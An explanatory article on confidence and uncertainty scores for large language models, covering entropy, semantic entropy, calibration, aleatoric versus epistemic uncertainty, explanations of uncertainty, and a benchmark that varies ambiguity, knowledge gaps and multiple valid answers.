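# Unexplained Confidence Scores in Large Language Models

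## What a confidence score is and what explaining it would mean

A confidence score is a number or phrase given with a large language model's answer to express how likely the answer is to be correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers developed the scores to let a person or a program tell the two apart. An uncertainty score serves the same purpose, but a high value means the answer is doubtful. The score is usually a single number with no explanation.

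A confidence score alone does not show why a model is uncertain. Suppose a doctor asks a model which antibiotic to give a 34-year-old woman with burning on urination and a urine test that points to infection. The model answers "nitrofurantoin" and adds that it is 70% confident. Its doubt may come from the question, which left out whether the woman is pregnant, whether she has allergies and how well her kidneys work, any of which can affect the choice of drug. If so, the doctor should question the patient. The model may instead never have learned which drugs the local bacteria resist, in which case the doctor should look that up. Or nothing may be wrong, because guidelines accept several first-line drugs for this infection and the model may have spread its probability over them. In that case, the doctor can write the prescription.

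### How the scores are computed

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The simplest scores read these probabilities directly. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

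If "nitrofurantoin" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Each additional token multiplies the product by another number below one, so long answers score low merely because they are long. Malinin and Gales corrected for length in 2021, and many later scores average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of summing them. Exponentiating that average gives 0.88 for the same three tokens, without any further computation by the model.

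Entropy uses the whole distribution at a step, including the tokens the model did not choose: H = −Σ p log p. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.6. If a single rival holds the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms); if forty rivals hold 0.01 each, it is 2.15. The chosen token's probability is the same in both cases. Both measures apply to wordings rather than meanings, so a model that would recommend the same drug every time, but could phrase the advice in twenty ways, will score as uncertain. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opinion question on which token probabilities are spread over many phrasings, although all the answers take the same stance.

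Scores based on agreement don't use the probabilities. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measures how much the answers agree. Suppose five runs of the antibiotic question produce "Nitrofurantoin", "I would give nitrofurantoin", "Macrobid" (a brand name for the same drug), "Fosfomycin" and "Trimethoprim". Cole and colleagues (2023) proposed using the share of samples that match the most frequent answer. Here that share is three in five if the software recognises the first three answers as the same drug, and one in five if it compares the exact text. Much of the later work has therefore focused on how to compare answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that count shared words, measure the distance between numerical representations of sentences,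 or use a separate classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some also paraphrase the question between runs. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and measure uncertainty by how loosely the network is connected. Two of these measures did best overall when *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, although the ranking varied by task.

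Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, combines agreement with entropy. The method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, where two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

The sum runs over the groups c, and p(c | x) adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group. Where a service hides those probabilities, a variant by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) substitutes each group's share of the samples. The five answers above fall into groups of three, one and one, with shares 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

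SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

Five answers with one meaning would give a score of 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. Liang and colleagues caution that the score is only as good as the entailment model's judgment of which answers mean the same thing. If that model fails to match Macrobid with nitrofurantoin, the answers split into groups of two, one, one and one, and the score rises to 1.33 even though the model that answered the question has not changed. No grouping method can expose a falsehood that the answering model has learned thoroughly, because the model will repeat it in all five answers.

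The five samples also show a difference between uncertainty and confidence, words that much of the literature uses interchangeably. The uncertainty, 0.95, describes the spread of all the answers the model might give to this question. Confidence, as Xia and colleagues use the word, can belong to a single answer. Measured by share of samples, it is 0.6 for nitrofurantoin and 0.2 for fosfomycin.

Another approach has the model judge its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes a method called P(True), in which the model is given a question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues also trained an additional output, P(IK), to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question before it proposes one. The training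 labels came from checking repeated samples of the model's answers. Ou and colleagues object that self-evaluation adds a second source of uncertainty, since the model can err in judging an answer as well as in producing it.

Verbal confidence is even simpler: the model writes a number or phrase as part of its reply. The 70% in the doctor's case is an example. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to do this in 2022, and Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that prompting alone can work, for instance by asking for the answer in one turn and the confidence in the next. The method works on any chatbot and takes little extra computation. But the stated confidence is often too high. The model generates it the same way as the rest of the reply, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the token probabilities or to what the model would say on a second run.

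When a model expresses confidence in a phrase such as "probably", somebody has to decide what number the phrase stands for. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to rate 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, with five workers rating each sentence. The team discarded ratings that fell outside the usual range for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Carelessness explains some of the loss, and the filter was strict, but with so many ratings discarded, the phrases are still only a loose measure of confidence. A small model trained on human ratings then predicted the average rating of new sentences with a mean squared error of about 51, compared with 183 for the best result from prompting GPT-5 and its smaller relatives.

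A growing number of methods estimate confidence from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, instead of from its output. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states for answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model. It also needs access to the hidden states, which commercial services seldom grant, so the choice among all these scores often depends on what the user is allowed to see and how many runs she can pay for.

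### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of success. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 70%, seven in ten are right. The customary measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

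ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin and n is the number of answers. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

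A score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a model gives seven right answers and three wrong ones, a score of 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but useless for finding the errors, with an AUROC of 0.5. A score of 95% on the right answers and 85% on the wrong ones ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its ECE, with bins ten points wide, is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29, mostly because the answers scored at 85% are never right. A developer with a set of marked answers can fix the second score's calibration by mapping its values to the observed frequencies, but no such mapping can make the constant score useful for finding errors, because it is the same for every answer.

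Real systems show milder versions of this. Tao and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-5-mini open-ended factual questions from the NQ-Open dataset and compared its stated percentages with a score based on the meanings of repeated samples. The stated percentages ranked the answers slightly better (AUROC 0.74 against 0.71) but were much worse calibrated (ECE 0.32 against 0.13). How well a score performs relative to others also varies with the kind of question. Xia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that verbal confidence was among the weaker methods on TriviaQA's trivia questions but among the best on the harder SimpleQA.

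Which property matters depends on the use. A clinic that sends the most doubtful fifth of its answers to a pharmacist needs discrimination, and the exact scores do not matter. A doctor who weighs a 30% chance of error against the harm of the wrong drug needs calibration. An automatic filter that replaces low-confidence answers with "I do not know", the standard application in the survey by Xia and colleagues, mainly needs a good ranking and a sensible threshold. None of these uses requires an explanation of the score, which is the main argument that a good score is often enough.

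A semantic entropy of 0.95 is not a probability, so it cannot be assessed for calibration until someone converts it into one. AUROC needs only an ordering of the scores, which may help explain its popularity. Of the 146 papers that Liang and colleagues found evaluating scores against correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Three sources of uncertainty recur in the literature under different names. The first is a knowledge gap, where the model has not learned a fact or skill it needs to answer the question. Ou and colleagues mention events after training as an example, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the case of a model trained mostly on English that has to handle a language with little written material. The second is input ambiguity, where the question can be read in more than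 one way or leaves out needed information, as when a user asks for the normal dose of a drug without saying whether the patient is a child. The third is output variability, where several different answers are correct. For example, a model asked for the first line of a story can give a different one on each of five runs without making a mistake.

These three sources of uncertainty call for different responses. Training data or a search tool can close a knowledge gap, but an ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question, even if the model knows the subject well. Output variability needs no remedy, except perhaps a notice to the user that other answers would serve as well. Statisticians commonly use a coarser split between aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025)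 notes that work on language models often overlooks even this distinction. There are also sources beyond these three. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) adds contradictions within the training data, which can make a model uncertain about a clear question with one right answer.

Some taxonomies use "source" to mean a place where variation enters or appears, which is not always a reason for doubt. Ou and colleagues list four such sources: the input, the model's parameters, the token distribution and the decoding process, which is the rule that turns probabilities into text. A flat token distribution can reflect ignorance, a vague question or a choice among equally good answers. Including decoding is still useful because raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the token distribution, makes answers more varied and increases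 semantic entropy without changing what the model has learned.

Most evaluation has ignored these distinctions. Of the 159 papers Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested whether a score predicts correct answers, while 3 tested whether it detects underspecified inputs, in which they include ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Researchers who grade a score solely by how well it predicts errors have little reason to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, since both produce errors. Benchmarks that deliberately vary the source of uncertainty, such as *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), are recent.

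### What an explanation could supply

An uncertainty explanation is an account of why a model is uncertain about an answer. In the antibiotic case, the phrase could mean quite different things.

An explanation could give the source of the uncertainty, such as "the question does not say whether the patient is pregnant" or "several drugs are equally suitable". A doctor could then decide whether to question the patient, consult a reference or go ahead.

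An explanation could instead identify the part of the input responsible for the score. An investigator can look for it by changing the question and seeing how the score changes. If adding "not pregnant, no allergies, normal kidney function" to a question about a patient raises the confidence from 70% to 90%, the omission of those facts accounted for some of the doubt. A careful investigator would also test an irrelevant clause of about the same length, such as one about the patient's job, to check that the score doesn't rise whenever the question gets longer. Methods that highlight words in the original question can't identify the missing facts, because no words in the question correspond to them.

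An explanation could instead describe the internal computation that produced the score, identifying which components of the network raised or lowered the confidence, and at what stage. Liang and colleagues distinguish four places to look: the updates that individual components write, the hidden state that sums those updates, the token probabilities computed from the hidden state, and the meanings of the resulting answers. Each step loses information, so a researcher who sees only the final text cannot recover which component was responsible. If a component's activity rises and falls with confidence, it may be contributing to the score, but a stronger test is to alter that activity and see whether the stated confidence changes.

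One kind of explanation does not provide the others. An engineer might find the exact circuit that produced the 70% and still be unable to tell the doctor anything about pregnancy. The doctor might learn that her question was incomplete from a system whose workings nobody understands. Demands that confidence scores be "explained" are hard to assess until it is clear which kind of explanation is wanted.

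Explaining a confidence score is different from explaining the answer. If asked to justify choosing nitrofurantoin, the model may write that the drug concentrates in the urine, where the infection is. That is true and a fair reason to choose the drug, but it doesn't explain why the model's confidence is 70% rather than 100%. The reasoning that many current models write out before they reply is also mainly an argument for the answer, though it may include some doubts.

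Explaining a confidence score also differs from measuring how uncertain an explanation is, a separate line of research whose papers have confusingly similar titles. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model break a question into sub-questions, answer each one and link the results into a graph of its reasoning. The method repeats this several times and computes how many edits would turn one graph into another. Large differences show that the model's reasoning is unstable. This is useful to know, but the method produces another score without explaining it.

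*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Li and Huai, 2025) uses medical questions and comes closer to the doctor's situation. Its method prompts a model to score each word of a question for its importance to the answer, then keeps the words above a threshold. The threshold is set on examples in which human annotators marked the essential words, using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees error rates on average if new questions resemble the old ones. At one setting, it guarantees that the selected words include, on average, at least 55% of those an annotator would mark. For one question about an injury, the selected words included "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting". These words account for the diagnosis, but the method does not identify which words, if any, lowered the model's confidence in it.

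### Faithfulness and appropriate reliance

An explanation can be sensible and still be false about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the model's output. Suppose the model tells the doctor that it is unsure because it does not know whether the patient is pregnant. She replies that the patient is not, and the confidence stays at 70%. The stated reason was medically sound, but it apparently wasn't what kept the confidence at 70%. Supplying the missing fact is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A faithful explanation can fail it if the model lowers its confidence for some unmentioned reason when it gains the fact, and an unfaithful one can pass if the model raises its confidence merely because someone supplied what it asked for.

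"Faithful" has other uses in this literature. Liang and colleagues apply it to agreement between two of a model's own uncertainty signals, such as the percentage it states and the consistency of its samples. Such agreement shows that the number matches the model's behaviour, but not whether any reason given for the number is the real one. Researchers working on summarisation and search often call an answer faithful when the documents supplied to the model support it.

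The usual standard for whether a score or an explanation helps its reader is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the example of ten answers with seven correct, a doctor who accepts them all makes three errors, and one who rejects them all loses seven correct answers. The constant score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the doctor do better than accepting everything, because it is the same for every answer. A score that discriminates between correct and wrong answers can help, if she takes it into account.

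It is easier to change how much people rely on a system than to make them rely on it appropriately. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on a system to how confident it appeared, which happens whether or not that confidence is justified. The reasons a model gives for its confidence could have the same effect. A fluent account of the model's doubts might lead the doctor to check the right thing, or it might reassure her about an answer she should have rejected. A study that records only how often people accept the advice cannot distinguish these outcomes.

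## Why one number cannot reveal its source

Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among four answers to a question. Each answer has a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is

H = −4 × (0.25 × log 0.25) = log 4 ≈ 1.386

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Quite different situations produce this value. Asked to name one of the giant planets of the solar system, the model may know all four and have no preference. Asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, it may know the dates for four countries but not which country the user means. Asked which of four officers commanded a ship in an obscure battle, it may be guessing.

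The model will be right whichever planet it names. The date it gives for the film has a one in four chance of being the one the user wanted, and its guess about the officer has the same chance of being right. A calibrated probability of being correct would therefore be 100% for the planet question and 25% for each of the other two, even though the user could settle the film question by naming a country and probably can't help with the officer.

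Single scores have two separate problems. Entropy rises with variety among correct answers as well as with doubt, which a better score could fix. But even an accurate probability of error doesn't show why the model might be wrong, and making it more accurate would not change that.

### How correct answers dilute the score

The planets are an instance of a general result in *Why Don't You Know?*. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, it can give each a probability of only 1/N. A common uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so every correct answer receives

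U = −log(1/N) = log N.

The score is log N when a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers. It is 0 for a question with one valid answer, 1.386 with four and 3.00 with twenty, although the model's knowledge is perfect in each case. Semantic entropy is also log N. It groups answers by meaning, which removes differences in wording, but valid answers such as Jupiter and Saturn differ in meaning and stay in separate groups, each with a share of 1/N.

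Real models rarely split their probability evenly, but dilution still occurs. Yang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Why Don't You Know?*, found that the probability of the top answer falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total probability of the valid answers stays about the same. A user would like to know that total, but computing it requires a list of the valid answers, and anyone with that list can check the answer directly.

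Input ambiguity can push the score in the opposite direction. If the model always assumes that the user lives in Britain, every sample gives the British release date and the semantic entropy is 0. The film question then looks safer than the planets question, which the model can't get wrong.

### Splitting the entropy in two

One response is to replace the single number with two, one for aleatoric and one for epistemic uncertainty. The usual test is whether more data would help: it could remove the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. The classical way to compute them uses several versions of a model, for instance copies trained from different random starting points:

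H[p(y | x)] = E_θ[H[p(y | x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x)

Here θ is a version of the model, and p(y | x) is the average of the versions' predictions. The left side is the total entropy of that average. The first term on the right is the average entropy within the versions, which serves as the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the version. It measures how much the versions disagree and serves as the epistemic part.

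If one version gives nitrofurantoin a probability of 100% and the other gives fosfomycin 100%, their average prediction is 50% for each drug, with a total entropy of log 2, or 0.693. Each version's own entropy is 0, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the whole 0.693 is epistemic. If both versions instead give each drug 50%, the average prediction and the total are unchanged, but the aleatoric part is 0.693 and the epistemic part is 0. Disagreement between the versions therefore can't be distinguished from uncertainty they share by looking at the total alone, without splitting it into these two parts.

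The names of the two parts can be misleading. Two versions that each split evenly between the drugs may have learned that the drugs are equally suitable. But they may instead both lack the relevant information, so that a page of the local prescribing guidelines would resolve their uncertainty. In that case, the formula has labelled a knowledge gap as aleatoric. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the aleatoric (irreducible) part should be the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data. The average entropy within today's versions is only an estimate of that quantity, and it can be far off.

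Researchers also disagree about the case of two models that are each sure of a different drug. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show that its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement, as in the formula, but almost zero if defined by how many models still fit the data, since training has narrowed an infinite range of candidates to two. A third group of researchers defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, and would need to know how many similar questions the model had seen.

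Even with an agreed definition, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may carry little separate information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The example they reproduce is an ensemble of image classifiers, so the correlations may not be as high in language models. Still, the results show that a formula with two terms can, in practice, yield only one number.

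### Why scores work on trivia and fail with several answers

If single scores are so uninformative, their success on standard tests needs explaining. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, trace it to the choice of questions. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution p\*, and split the total differently from the classical formula:

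CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The cross-entropy on the left is the total uncertainty. The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, is the epistemic part, and it is zero only when the two match.

On a trivia question with one right answer y\*, H(p\*) is zero and the epistemic part reduces to −log p(y\*). High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much of it on the right answer. For example, if there are four possible answers and the entropy is at least 1, no answer can have a probability above about 0.67, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.40.

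Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee because a model can be confident and wrong, but a model that performs well on average can't make such errors often. Suppose its average loss is 0.3 and it puts at least 95% on one answer in 80% of cases. Each time that answer is wrong, the loss is at least −log 0.05, or about 3, so these errors can make up at most a tenth of all predictions. At least seven in eight of the confident predictions must therefore be right. Together, the two bounds mean that entropy must track a model's ignorance on questions with a single answer.

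Both bounds fail once p\* can take any shape. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction p over K answers, one possible truth makes the epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least log K. If the truth equals p, the divergence is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model considered least likely, the divergence is −log of the probability the model gave it, which is at least log K because the smallest of K probabilities can't exceed 1/K. For a model that gives four drugs 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 if those percentages match the truth and 2.30 if one of the 10% drugs is the only right answer. Any score computed from p alone has the same value in both cases, so even the complete distribution isn't enough to identify the source of the uncertainty.

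Using several versions of the model has the same problem. Two versions that are each sure of a different drug disagree as much as possible. But if the drugs are equally suitable, the average of their predictions is exactly right, so the epistemic uncertainty, measured against the truth, is zero.

These results show what can happen but not how often. To find out, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing sets of questions with several answers and counted how often each answer appeared with the question's subject in English Wikipedia. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. The team then measured how well each score ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, on the same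 scale as AUROC.

| Score, for Gemma 3 12B | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Non-linear probe on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Across six models and seven scores, no result on MAQA\* exceeded 0.65. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores ranked the wrong way round, so that high entropy went with a better match to the truth. This makes sense because low entropy on a question with many equally good answers would mean that the model had missed most of them. A reader who knew how much ambiguity to expect could therefore interpret the entropy correctly. Tomov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in not knowing this.

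They use "ambiguity" to mean output variability, which no clarification would remove. Their standard of truth is also stricter than most users'. A model that puts 98% on "heat" and 1% on each of the other two components will almost always give a correct answer. Yet its divergence from the Wikipedia shares is about 1.9, more than the 1.386 of a model guessing blindly among four answers to a trivia question. The experiment therefore shows that scores fail to reveal a mismatch with the frequency of facts in text, but not that they are equally bad at identifying wrong answers.

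*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tests more directly whether a score reveals its source. It measures how well each of six scores from Llama 3.1 8B, used alone, separates ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. On the AmbigQA dataset, every score had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, barely above chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's middle-layer hidden states reached 0.73, so the hidden states contained some information about ambiguity that the scores did not. On TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are underspecified, the hidden states reached only 0.56, no better than the scores.

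### What changes when a model can ask

The discussion above assumes a fixed question, but a chatbot can ask for more information. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the aleatoric and epistemic labels then lose their meaning. In the Harry Potter example, no amount of training can reveal the country from the user's words alone, so the uncertainty is irreducible and hence aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country she means, so the uncertainty is reducible and hence epistemic. If she doesn't know or won't say, it becomes irreducible again, even though the true answer hasn't changed.

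Kirchhof and colleagues adopt a view from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's 2009 work on engineering models. In this view, the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only indicate which uncertainties someone intends to reduce. Saying that a chatbot's uncertainty is "60% aleatoric" would therefore have no fixed meaning until somebody states which questions the chatbot may ask and which sources it may consult.

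Young (2026) proves a related point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In an example, J is the result of a hidden fair coin toss. A model trains on examples from one region, where each label is a fresh fair toss unrelated to J, and then predicts a label in a second region, where every label equals J. The mutual-information measure counts the full log 2 of uncertainty as epistemic, because knowing J would remove it. But no number of training examples from the first region reduces it, so it can't be epistemic under the usual definition, which is the uncertainty that more data removes. A single example from the second region removes it entirely. The standard measure and the standard definition therefore contradict each other.

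Young's solution is to call uncertainty reducible only relative to a way of acquiring information. More examples of the same kind may not help, even when one observation of a different kind would settle the matter. The doctor's unfinished question about the antibiotic is similar. Another million pages on urinary infections wouldn't reveal whether this patient is pregnant, but the doctor can find out by asking her.

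The critics of the two-way split object to its categories, but few of them think a single number would do better. Kirchhof and colleagues want systems to describe the competing possibilities, why the model is uncertain between them and what information would help. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) propose separate scores for input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and the randomness of sampling, each tied to a remedy: a clarifying question, a search, or a different sampling setting. They warn that the scores are not shares of a total, because a vague question also makes the samples more varied.

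### When a calibrated score is enough

The source of the doubt matters only if it can change what someone does. Suppose a system can either accept the model's answer or defer to a human expert. Accepting a wrong answer loses 10 units, and deferring loses 1. If the answer is correct with probability c, accepting it loses 10 × (1 − c) units on average, so the system should accept when c is above 90% and defer when it is below. At 70%, accepting loses 3 units on average and deferring loses 1, so the system should defer whether the question was vague or the model ignorant.

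The argument comes from decision theory. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best given her current beliefs. If she must predict a number and her loss is the square of her error, this uncertainty is the variance. If she must state a probability distribution and her loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth, it is the entropy. For the choice between accepting and deferring, it is the smaller of 10 × (1 − c) and 1, which depends only on c. On this account, semantic entropy fails in the planets example because it measures uncertainty for a different decision. A calibrated probability of being correct would be 100%, and the system would rightly accept the answer.

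One reply is that the source might reveal something about c. Suppose half the answers scored at 70% come from clear questions and are right 92% of the time, while the other half come from ambiguous questions and are right only 48% of the time. The 70% score is perfectly calibrated on average, but a system that could identify the clear questions would accept those answers, with an average loss of 0.8 each, which is 0.2 less than the loss from deferring.

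A defender of single scores can accept this and reply that 70% was a coarse estimate, and that a better method would have reported 92% and 48%. On this view, information about ambiguity should be used to calculate the score, but whoever uses the score doesn't need to see it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues built a system that works this way. One small network predicts errors on ambiguous questions and another predicts errors on clear ones, and the system combines their outputs into a single score, weighted by the estimated chance that the question is ambiguous. They measured the benefit with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when using the score to choose which answers to reject works no better than chance, and 100 when it works perfectly. Information about ambiguity raised the ratio by more than 10 points for some scores on standard datasets.

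### Where the argument runs out

Most methods do not start with the calibrated probability that the defence assumes. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that prevailing scores measure only how consistent a model's answers are with one another. Mapping such scores to success rates on a set of marked answers yields a probability, but that probability depends on the mix of questions in the set.

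Suppose half the marked questions with an entropy of 1.386 resemble the planets example, where every answer is right, and half resemble the officer example, where one in four is. The developer maps 1.386 to a 62.5% chance of being right. If the system then moves to a clinic where nine in ten such questions have several right answers, the true figure is 92.5%, and the system defers when it should accept. If only one in ten do, the true figure is 32.5%. The calibration holds for the original mix of sources but not for these others. Someone who monitored only the score could not anticipate the change, so the source can matter to the developer even if the user never needs it.

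The defence also assumes that the system can only accept or defer. Suppose it can first ask the user a clarifying question, at a penalty of 0.3. At 70% confidence, if the cause is ambiguity and the reply resolves it completely, the system can accept the answer without risk. If the cause is a knowledge gap that the user can't fill, the confidence stays at 70% and the system has to defer anyway.

| Action at 70% confidence | Average cost if the cause is ambiguity | Average cost if the cause is a knowledge gap |
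|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 | 3 |
| Defer | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then take the better choice | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The best action is to ask for clarification on the ambiguous question and to defer on the knowledge gap. Both answers have the same, perfectly accurate confidence, so no rule based on confidence alone can choose correctly in both cases. Asking is better than deferring only if the reply raises the confidence above 93%, because the 0.3 penalty for asking plus the expected penalty for a wrong answer must be less than the penalty of 1 for deferring.

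The value of knowing the source depends on how often each cause occurs. If ambiguity accounts for a share q of the answers at 70%, always asking has an average loss of 1.3 − q, which is lower than that of always deferring once q exceeds 0.3. When q is 0.5, always asking has an average loss of 0.8, compared with 0.65 for a perfect diagnosis of the cause. The largest possible reduction from a perfect diagnosis is 0.21 per question, when q is exactly 0.3. An unreliable or resource-intensive diagnosis could cancel this limited gain. When nearly all the doubt has one cause, a fixed rule does almost as well as a perfect diagnosis.

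To get this right, the system needs a second number, the chance that a reply would settle the matter, but not an explanation in words. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises a proposal by Bickford Smith and colleagues that provides for such numbers. In it, the epistemic part of uncertainty is the amount by which the expected loss should fall once further data arrives under a stated policy for collecting it. A search tool and a second opinion would each have their own figure. "Ambiguity" and "knowledge gap" are then convenient names for cases in which different remedies are likely to work.

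A designer can compute such figures only for remedies she has thought of. The doctor might call the laboratory or examine the patient again, and she has to know what is in doubt to choose between them. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly accept that a well-calibrated number is better when its recipient is another program, which can apply a threshold to a number far more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. They expect a written account of the possibilities to be more useful to a human decision-maker, but they offer only slight evidence for this. They cite an earlier study in which some users reported trusting answers blindly once the stated confidence was high enough.

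## Benchmarks that control the source of uncertainty

Testing how a confidence score responds to different sources of uncertainty requires changing the source while keeping the rest of the question as similar as possible. Most question sets don't allow this. If the ambiguous questions come from one dataset and the clear ones from another, they also differ in topic, difficulty and answer length, and any of these can change the score. *Why Don't You Know?*, by Maiya Goloburda and colleagues, uses three versions of every question to avoid this problem.

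### One question in three versions

The team started from 592 questions in MAQA, a dataset that lists the correct answers to each question. For the single-answer version, they picked one answer at random and had GPT-5 rewrite the question so that only that answer was correct. A model that gets such a question wrong has a knowledge gap. For the many-answer version, GPT-5 rephrased the original question to ask for any one correct answer, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

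The ambiguous version is the single-answer version with a necessary detail removed. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, a question about an Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region (Dogri) becomes one about the language of "that region". The new question still has only one right answer once somebody names the region, so the uncertainty can't be increased by there being several correct answers.

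Graduate students checked every question and used Google to confirm the answers to the single-answer ones. They edited 67 of the single-answer questions, 48 of the many-answer ones and 218 of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 was bad at writing ambiguous questions. It either removed so much context that only "Who said that?" remained, or left enough to give the answer away. Dropping every question with a rejected version left 539 of each kind, 1,617 in all.

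These questions are easier to recognise as ambiguous than many real ones. A phrase like "that region" makes it obvious that information is missing, whereas the doctor's question about the antibiotic seems complete.

Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 answered each question in one sentence. The team computed 16 scores for the answers. Five use token probabilities, five use agreement between samples, and five combine the two. The last is verbal confidence, for which the model receives the question again with its own answer and outputs a probability that the answer is correct.

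GPT-5 also marked the answers. It counted a reply to an ambiguous question as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. A human annotator marked a sample of 50 answers per model and question type, and agreed with GPT-5 on 98% of single-answer questions, 99.3% of many-answer questions and all the ambiguous ones. A rate of 99.3% is possible with 150 answers but not with 250, so the check seems to have covered three of the five models. Even so, marking errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as those below.

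### The prediction–rejection ratio

The benchmark grades a score by how well it selects answers to reject. The software rejects the most uncertain answer first, then the next, and after each rejection computes the share of the remaining answers that are right. This gives a curve of accuracy against the rejection rate. The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area A under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that rejects all the wrong answers first:

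PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Chance performance again scores 0, but a perfect score is 1 here rather than the 100 that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at 75% rejection because a system that rejects nearly everything is useless.

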